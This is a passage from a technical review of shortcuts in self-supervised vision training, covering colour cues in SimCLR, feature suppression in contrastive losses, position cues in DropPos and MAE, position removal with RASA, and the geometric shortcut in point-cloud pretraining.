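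The researchers then tested alterations one at a time and in pairs. They first cropped and resized each photograph, then altered only one of the two copies. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet.

| Alteration of one copy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Colour distortion only | 18.8 |
| Cropping only | 33.1 |
| Cropping, then rotation | 30.2 |
| Cropping, then blanking out a square | 33.9 |
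| Cropping, then blurring | 35.0 |
| Cropping, then noise | 39.9 |
| Cropping, then Sobel filtering | 46.0 |
| Cropping, then colour distortion | 56.3 |

Distorting the colours before cropping gave almost the same result, 55.8%. All these scores are lower than SimCLR's usual ones because altering only one copy makes training less effective.

Colour distortion works poorly alone, probably because both copies then show the same part of the photograph. A network can match them by their outlines without using colour or recognising anything. Cropping makes the outlines differ but leaves the colours alike, so using both alterations blocks both shortcuts. With either one alone, the network could match the copies almost perfectly but learned a poor representation.

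The Sobel filter, which picks out edges and discards flat areas of colour, gave the second-largest improvement over cropping alone. That fits the histogram explanation, although the filter also changes much else in the image.

Varying the strength of the colour distortion gives stronger evidence. With both copies altered, raising it from an eighth of the standard strength to the full strength improved SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. If colour distortion were simply a good way of varying training images, both networks should have improved. Hiding the copies' colours should help only SimCLR, because only the matching task can be solved by comparing those colours.

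*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, repeats the comparison with both copies altered. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7% when training included neither random colour changes nor random conversion to grey. Either one alone prevented most of that loss, with accuracy at 61.9% for colour changes and 63.7% for conversion to grey. BYOL, which doesn't compare different photographs, fell less without either, from 72.5% to 63.4%. SimCLR can almost complete its task by using colour histograms to tell photographs apart, whereas BYOL can still improve by learning more about what two copies of a photograph share.

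Accuracy on the matching task is again a poor guide to the quality of the representation. In the SimCLR experiments, a network that found the partner 87.8% of the time scored 64.4% in linear evaluation. Another, trained without scaling its vectors to equal length, found the partner 91.7% of the time but scored 57.2%.

### What colour distortion costs

Colour distortion blocks a colour shortcut in contrastive training, as grey patches and chroma blurring did in the patch tasks. The program changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each copy of an image independently, and turns some copies grey. But the loss is lowest when a flower gets the same vector whether it appears red, purple or grey, so training pushes the network towards discarding the flower's colour.

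SimCLR limits this damage with a *projection head*, two extra layers that are removed after training. The loss applies to the head's output, so the head can discard information that the layers before it keep. The SimCLR paper tested this by training small networks to identify how a picture had been altered. They identified its rotation 67.6% of the time from the representation before the head, but only 25.6% of the time from the one after it, where guessing would score 25%. The difference was much smaller for recognising grey pictures (99.3% and 97.4%). However, this test provides little evidence about how much useful colour information survives, because a network can tell that a picture is grey without being able to tell the colour of a flower.

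Results on later tasks are equally hard to interpret. In linear evaluation, a large SimCLR network scored 48.4% on bird species, 8 points below the same network trained with labels. It was 8.8 points behind on car models (60.0% against 68.8%), where body colour should matter little, and 2.6 points behind on aircraft. On flowers, where colour should help, it was slightly ahead. Since the network fell at least as far behind on cars as on birds, the gap on birds need not come from lost colour information.

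Some researchers have left colour distortion out of their augmentations. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that it somewhat improved the classification of aurora images but made the representation worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers used only cropping and flipping. Another option is to add a second pretext task that the network cannot solve using colour. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022), leaving out random colour changes lowered BYOL's score on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, but by only 0.61 points when the network also had to predict rotations.

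Like a colour fringe, a shared colour distribution lets a network solve the pretext task without recognising objects, and both cues also appear in new photographs. A fringe shows where a patch lay relative to the optical centre but reveals little about its contents, whereas overall colour can indicate a forest, a beach or a ripe fruit. A designer can therefore remove fringes with little loss if the treatment preserves the objects' own colours, but the network should ideally learn colour distributions and other features as well.

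### When an easy feature suppresses others

Contrastive networks often learn only some of the features that could solve their task, a failure called *feature suppression*. Robinson and colleagues define it strictly, saying that a network suppresses a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which concerns the diagnosis of a form of leukaemia, instead lists target features and defines suppression as missing at least one of them in the representation.

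Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets with competing features they could control. In one, they placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier then recognised digits of the smaller size.

| Width of second digit (pixels) | Trained with labels (%) | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 (%) | Untrained (%) |
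|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit began to fall when the other digit became much easier to use. The small digit stayed the same size, so its size alone cannot explain the fall. SimCLR recognised the larger digit at least 97.7% of the time throughout. Competition alone does not cause suppression either, since SimCLR was about as accurate with eight digits of equal size on the canvas as with one.

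A second dataset has a handwritten digit printed in nine places on each ImageNet photograph. Increasing the number of different digits made the digit a better way to identify the photograph. SimCLR's representation then got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects, while a network trained on object labels was hardly affected.

Their third dataset added channels of random bits to each image, identical at every pixel and in both copies. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Fifteen bits have 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about 3% share their value with another image. Larger batches make shared values more common, but each further bit requires a batch twice as large, and 30 bits would require more than a billion images. Other contrastive losses did not prevent the problem, and BYOL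 also showed it in preliminary tests. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, suffered much less.

The random bits resemble colour fringes more than the digits do, because they carry no information about the image's content. They are also a far easier cue, because they are noise-free and present in every image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, so the experiments show how suppression works rather than how often it happens in ordinary photographs.

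### Why a low loss does not prevent suppression

With many wrong candidates, the contrastive loss is lowest when the two copies of a photograph have the same vector and the vectors of different photographs are spread evenly in all directions. If colour alone can spread them evenly, learning shape as well cannot lower the loss. Robinson and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised, evenly spread features. For any such feature, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes all its values.

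They also trained 33 networks on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. The comparison has a weakness, because they trained the networks at different temperatures but computed every loss at τ = 0.5. This choice favours networks trained at 0.5, and high temperatures also favoured colour.

The proof does not show which of the equally good solutions training will find. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this in a linear model with a related loss. They ranked features by variance, which measures how strongly a feature separates the images. A vector of *p* numbers can represent roughly *p* − 1 features, and the solution with the smallest weights keeps those with the highest variance. If the feature that identifies the class ranks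 too low, this solution leaves it out, although another solution with the same loss includes it.

In the simulations, gradient descent behaved as predicted, but researchers still disagree about whether it generally favours small weights. The theory suggests using longer vectors. With one random bit added to CIFAR-100 images, making the network 32 times as wide raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.67% to 38.51%. Widening also makes the whole network more capable, so the longer vector may explain only part of the gain.

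Xue and colleagues also analysed a second case, in which longer vectors don't help. Nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature, and the alterations preserve that feature better than they preserve the class. A photograph's colour distribution is such a feature when cropping is the only alteration. They conclude that the alterations have to disrupt the easy feature, as colour distortion does.

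### Changing the similarities during training

A designer can also make the matching harder by lowering the temperature or by using wrong candidates that resemble the right one. Robinson and colleagues found that either change improved how well the model represented shape and texture but worsened how well it represented colour. They proved that in the extreme case, where all the candidates share a feature, the best solution suppresses that feature because it cannot help to choose between them. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio representations, lists among recent remedies a method that draws the wrong candidates from the same cluster as the example. The same trade-off could affect that method.

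They call their own remedy, the change in similarities described earlier, *implicit feature modification*. It avoids the trade-off because training also uses the ordinary loss. The change is equivalent to moving the partner's vector a distance ε away from the copy's vector and every wrong candidate's vector ε towards it, which raises the loss more than any other moves of that length. Since the vectors have length 1, this subtracts ε from the partner's similarity and adds ε to the others.

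In the earlier example, an ε of 0.1 lowers the partner's similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises the other similarities from 0 to 0.1. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.94 to 0.68, and the slope of the loss becomes −0.32, more than five times as steep. The copy therefore provides a useful training signal again, while the ordinary loss still trains the network to keep the easy feature.

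On the artificial images, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains on photographs were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, averaged over five runs. On medical images, a linear model using the representation explained 61.5% of the variance in a measure of lung function, up from 56.6%.

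Classifiers averaged 55.5% with the method and 56.7% without it on a test of how well they could use faint pixel patterns that people cannot interpret. The method therefore does not remove such low-level cues, and a designer who wants a network to ignore them still has to alter the images.

*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on the same proof and traces suppression to the requirement that vectors spread evenly. It proposes using unbalanced optimal transport, a way of matching distributions that penalises departures from the target instead of forbidding them.

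Image-text encoders such as CLIP also learn by contrastive matching, but they match each photograph with its caption. The two share no pixels, so a colour histogram helps only to the extent that the caption reflects the photograph's colours. A network gains nothing from visual details that captions never reflect, and may not learn them. Text-supervised encoders still learn low-level cues, however. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, they retained the clearest traces of image processing.

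## Position and pixel cues in masked-image and transformer training

Contrastive training compares whole images. When a network instead has to place or reconstruct parts of a single image, it can infer the answer from borders and positions, as networks did in the older patch puzzles. The network is now usually a *vision transformer*, which receives each patch's position as part of its input.

### Patches and position codes

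A vision transformer processes an image as follows:

1. Cut the image into a grid of touching squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Multiply the 768 colour values of each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch.
3. Add a *position code* to each vector. The code is itself a vector, and each cell of the grid has its own, which is the same for every image.
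4. Pass the vectors through *attention* layers, where each patch's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other patches.

Attention ignores patch order, so without position codes, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs. The codes are the network's only direct information about where each patch lay. If they are present, predicting a patch's position is trivial, because the network only has to recognise one of 196 fixed vectors and can ignore the picture.

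Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022), in *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*, removed the position codes from every patch and trained a transformer to assign each patch to one of the 196 cells, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. When the network could use all the patches, it placed them almost perfectly. Matching borders could account for much of this accuracy because the patches touch, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with gaps between patches.

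They made the task harder by choosing a random subset of *context patches*. The network still had to predict the position of every patch, but each patch could receive information only from the context. On ImageNet, a context of 25% of the patches worked best. Training with smaller contexts also produced better features for nearest-neighbour classification, though the best features came from the middle layers rather than the last.

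After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the same architecture trained only on labels. But the representation remained tied to position. Vectors from the same cell were correlated even between unrelated images, and Zhai and colleagues warn that the method is not designed for linear evaluation.

### DropPos

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *DropPos*, argue that removing every code creates a mismatch, because the network first meets position codes during fine-tuning. They also expected an undamaged image to make the puzzle too easy. Their method therefore removes most of the patches and most of the remaining codes:

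1. Discard 147 of the 196 patches at random, which leaves 49 visible.
2. Keep the codes of 12 visible patches as anchors. Replace the codes of the other 37 with one shared, learned vector.
3. Pass the 49 patches through the transformer and a small decoder, which gives each patch a probability for each of the 196 cells.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the 37 patches without codes.

The table shows results for different shares of hidden patches. Each network was a medium-sized transformer, fine-tuned for each task. Detection is scored by average precision on the COCO dataset. Segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel, is scored by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU) on the ADE20K dataset. For each class, this metric divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover together, then averages the result over classes.

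| Patches hidden (%) | ImageNet (%) | Detection | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.94 | 34.10 | 31.66 |
| 25 | 82.02 | 37.05 | 32.80 |
| 50 | 82.78 | 38.45 | 36.33 |
| 75 | 82.96 | 42.14 | 40.68 |
| 90 | 82.81 | 41.06 | 40.30 |

With no patches hidden, the network placed about 99% of patches correctly but scored 8 points lower on detection than the standard version. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1 point, so testing classification alone would have understated the damage.

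The network trained on complete images placed only 11% of patches correctly when three quarters of a test image were missing, while the standard version placed 67%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the first network had solved the task superficially. But the low score could also reflect its lack of training on incomplete images, so the scores on later tasks are stronger evidence.

Hiding patches also makes it harder to match borders. With 75% of patches hidden, a patch away from the edge of the image has on average one visible neighbour along its sides instead of four, and about a third of such patches have none. Border matching remains possible for the other two thirds.

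The number of anchors matters too. Dropping the codes of only a quarter of the visible patches lowered detection to 38.0, probably because the many remaining anchors make the puzzle easy. Dropping all the codes, as Zhai and colleagues had done, lowered it only to 41.5. The mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning therefore seems to harm detection less than an easy puzzle does.

#### Patches that look the same

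As in the jigsaw task, patches of plain sky leave the network guessing. DropPos reduces the penalty for such mistakes in two ways.

*Position smoothing* spreads the target over nearby cells. A cell at distance *d* from the true one gets a share proportional to exp(−*d*/σ²), where σ falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. If *d* is measured in cells, each adjacent cell starts with 37% of the true cell's share, and a true cell in the middle of the image starts with about 15% of the total. The true cell's share reaches 100% by the end of training.

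*Attentive reconstruction* gives more weight to patches that resemble the image as a whole. The weight is proportional to exp(*s*/0.1), where *s* is the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and a vector that summarises the image. A dog patch with a similarity of 0.6 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of a sky patch with a similarity of 0.3.

Without smoothing, the network did slightly better on the pretext task but learned a worse representation. It placed 88.8% of patches correctly, against 87.8% with smoothing (averaged over 16 test settings), but its detection score fell from 42.1 to 40.3. Leaving out attentive reconstruction had much the same effect.

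How much the two measures help is less certain. The researchers tested six variants of them, one of which only started σ at 2 instead of 1, and all six scored between 40.2 and 40.7 on detection. It would be odd for such a small change to lower the score as much as removing smoothing altogether. They report one score per setting, so the standard version's 42.1 may be partly luck.

With longer pretraining, DropPos reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 83.6% for MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches. It also scored 0.4 points higher in detection and 0.8 higher in segmentation. These leads are small, but DropPos needed half as many passes through the training images.

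#### Does better placement mean better recognition?

Wang and colleagues also froze three pretrained networks, removed 75% of the position codes and trained a linear layer to predict each patch's position in the image grid. Its accuracy was 77.3% for DropPos, 63.1% for MAE and 43.2% for MoCo v3, a contrastive method. After they fine-tuned the networks to classify images, accuracy rose to 88.0%, 82.5% and 78.0%, respectively.

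They conclude that image classification needs a good sense of location. The rise shows that fine-tuning made positions easier to read from the features but, as with other probes, it doesn't show that the classifier uses them. A network could also score higher by getting better at comparing the textures of nearby patches.

#### Colour fringes in position prediction

Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether their networks use chromatic aberration. A rough calculation suggests that aberration could reveal only a patch's approximate position. In a badly fringed photograph with an *e* of 0.002, moving one cell changes the green offset by 16 × 0.002 = 0.032 pixels. At the steep edge in the earlier example, where brightness changes by 50 levels per pixel, that is 1.6 levels. From one side of the image to the other, the offset changes by about 0.42 pixels, or 21 levels,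 which is much easier to detect.

The anchors in DropPos could make fringes more useful than they were in the relative-position task. A patch at **r** has a green offset of −*e*(**r** − **c**), where **c** is the optical centre. Two anchors at known positions are in principle enough to estimate both *e* and **c**, including the sign of *e*. The network could then place other patches roughly, even if the photograph came from an unusual lens or was cropped off-centre. A designer could test this by changing the green offsets of the patches without position codes and checking whether their predicted positions move.

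Nor did Shen and colleagues test whether the independent colour changes in their 2026 relative-position task prevent the network from using fringes.

### Why masked-image training hides most of the picture

Masked-image modelling hides the contents of some patches but keeps their position codes. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAE, in which a vision transformer, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder and position code for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches. After training, the user keeps the encoder and discards the decoder.

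The shortcut in this task is to predict a hidden patch from its neighbours. If one patch is missing from a brick wall, a network can fill the gap by extending the rows of bricks on either side, without learning to recognise walls. The position codes do not provide a shortcut, because they give the hidden patch's location but not its contents.

Hiding more patches leaves the model fewer visible neighbours from which to fill in a missing patch. At 15%, the share of words that the language model BERT typically hides, all four patches bordering a missing patch away from the image's edge are visible about 52% of the time. At 75%, this falls to about 0.4%, and almost a third of the missing patches have no visible neighbour along any side.

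Kaiming He and colleagues found that linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily as they hid more patches, from 54.6% to 73.5% at the best setting, and that hiding 75% worked well. Fine-tuning was less sensitive to the share hidden. Any share between 40% and 80% worked well, and every setting they tested did better than the 82.5% they obtained without pretraining.

The arrangement of the hidden patches matters as well as their number, as the table shows.

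| Hidden patches | Share hidden (%) | Linear evaluation (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| All but a regular grid | 75 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Large blocks | 50 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks | 75 | 63.9 | 82.8 |

The regular grid keeps one patch in every four, so nearly every missing patch touches a visible one at a side or corner. It hides as much of the image as the random mask, but linear evaluation accuracy is 7.5 points lower, which is good evidence that visible neighbours make the task too easy. Masking 75% of the image in large blocks makes the task too hard, because many missing patches are far from anything visible and the network has little to infer them from.

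Adding random colour changes lowered MAE's linear evaluation accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%, whereas SimCLR, a contrastive method, depends on them. An MAE network has to reproduce the colours of the hidden patches, so it cannot complete its task just by detecting that two views have similar colours.

#### How much the features reveal about objects

Hiding most of the image does not guarantee features that a linear classifier can use. Predicting pixels requires detail that recognition doesn't need, and He and colleagues suggest that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstruction. Linear evaluation accuracy was 65.5% with one block of layers in the decoder and 73.5% with eight, because the encoder has to do more of the reconstruction when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning removed almost all of the difference (84.8% and 84.9%), since it can adapt the encoder's last layers.

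In later tests on frozen features, MAE scored well below newer methods. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) compared networks by linear evaluation on 11 classification datasets. A very large MAE network averaged 77.5%, while a smaller network trained with DINOv2, which predicts learned descriptions of hidden patches instead of their pixels, averaged 90.1%.

The gap was small on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 (96.1% against 99.2%) but much larger on car models (56.1% against 89.9%) and bird species (57.2% against 90.3%). Some of it may come from the training data, since the DINOv2 network learned from 13 million images and the original MAE networks from 1.3 million. DINOv2 also trains the network to match different crops of an image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels.

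### Position in the features of current encoders

A position code that does no harm during pretraining can still distort the finished representation. If the code strongly affects a patch's vector, any method that compares vectors will match patches from the same corner of different photographs. Doersch and colleagues saw such matches in 2015, but their network had inferred the position from colour fringes.

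Venkataramanan and colleagues measured how strongly DINOv2's patch vectors cluster by position. They grouped the vectors for patches from many photographs into about 65,000 clusters by similarity. For each cluster, they calculated the *entropy* of its patches' locations, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the cluster's patches in a given cell of the image grid. A cluster whose patches all come from one cell has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over 256 cells has an entropy of 8 bits.

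Many DINOv2 clusters had low entropy and contained patches from a fixed place in the image. Image content could explain part of this, as with nearest neighbours, so the measurement is more convincing for comparing two versions of the same network than for measuring bias in one.

#### Removing the position from the vectors

Their remedy, *removal of absolute spatial attributes* (RASA), works on a network that has already been through pretraining:

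1. Train a linear layer to predict the row and column of each patch from its vector **z**.
2. Turn the layer's two weight vectors into two perpendicular directions of length 1, **u** and **v**.
3. Subtract the parts of **z** that lie along them: **z**′ = **z** − (**z**·**u**)**u** − (**z**·**v**)**v**.
4. Repeat with the new vectors until the linear layer stops improving, which typically takes eight or nine rounds.

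Each round removes two directions, so eight rounds remove 16 of the 768 dimensions in a medium-sized transformer. Together, the subtractions amount to multiplying by one fixed matrix, which the researchers merge into the network's last layer, so the encoder runs at the same speed as before. About 10,000 images are enough to find the directions.

RASA spread the clusters over more of the image, but the gain on later tasks was small. With a method that labels each patch by finding similar patches in other labelled images, mIoU rose from 76.2 to 76.7 on Pascal VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20K. With a trained linear classifier, the scores stayed at 89.4 and 46.0, probably because the classifier can learn to ignore directions that carry only position, while a direct comparison of vectors uses every direction.

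The same paper reports a larger improvement on ADE20K, from 31.6 to 35.0, but this also reflects fine-tuning on larger images, which probably accounts for most of the gain. The separate comparison of RASA covers only segmentation, so it does not show whether removing position information harms tasks that may need it, such as estimating depth.

RASA removes only the positional information that a linear layer can extract, so a more complex classifier might still recover the position. It is also applied after pretraining, so it cannot help a network that learned less about objects because position was an easy cue. Venkataramanan and colleagues report that an initial analysis also found signs of positional bias in DINOv3, a newer encoder.

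### When coordinates describe the shape

Position reveals much more in three-dimensional data than in images. A *point cloud* represents a room as a set of points on its surfaces, each with coordinates and features such as colour. An image's pixel grid is the same whatever the picture shows, so hiding the colours of a region hides everything in it. A point cloud's coordinates trace the shape of the furniture even without any colour, and a program cannot simply withhold them, because the network needs them to determine which points are neighbours.

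Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025), in *Sonata*, call the resulting failure the *geometric shortcut*. They picked a point on the arm of a sofa and checked which other points had similar vectors. With one earlier method, these were points whose surfaces faced the same way, and with another, points at the same height. The loss in such training also tended to fall quickly at first, as SimCLR's did on watermarked images.

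Linear evaluation pointed to the same problem. On ScanNet, a dataset of scanned indoor rooms, the best earlier method scored 21.8% mIoU at naming the object each point belonged to. DINOv2 features, computed from photographs of the rooms and transferred to the points, scored 63.1%. A network trained from scratch on the labels reached 77.6%, so the point clouds contained enough information for the task.

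Wu and colleagues made fine geometry harder to use and encouraged the network to rely more on the input features:

- They removed the decoder, which had brought the vectors back to the original fine resolution, and applied the loss to coarser groups of points.
- They shifted the coordinates of masked points randomly, by about twice as much as the other points.
- They hid small areas at first and larger ones later. The width of the hidden areas grew from 10 to 40 centimetres and their share of the scene from 30% to 70% over the first 5% of training, so that the network would learn to use colours and other features before the task became hard.

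Removing the decoder raised the linear evaluation score from 20.7% to 60.4%, by far the largest gain from any of these measures. It also lengthened the vectors from 96 to 512 numbers, which gives a linear classifier more features to use, so less geometric detail may explain only part of the gain. The final network scored 72.5%, but by then the researchers had enlarged the training set from about 23,000 to 140,000 scenes and the network from 39 to 108 million parameters.

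Fine-tuning again reduced the difference. With all the ScanNet labels, the pretrained network reached 79.4%, only 1.8 points more than training from scratch. With labels for 1% of the scenes, it reached 45.3%, compared with 25.8% from scratch, so the better representation helped most when labels were scarce.

Wu and colleagues describe the geometric shortcut as unique to three-dimensional data. Position also leaks into the features of image transformers, but a position code is the same for every photograph, whereas a point cloud's coordinates describe the scene itself, which makes them an easier and more useful cue. A second network could still reconstruct the surfaces of rooms from Sonata's frozen features, so the remedies had kept Sonata from relying on geometry alone without making it discard the shape of the scene.
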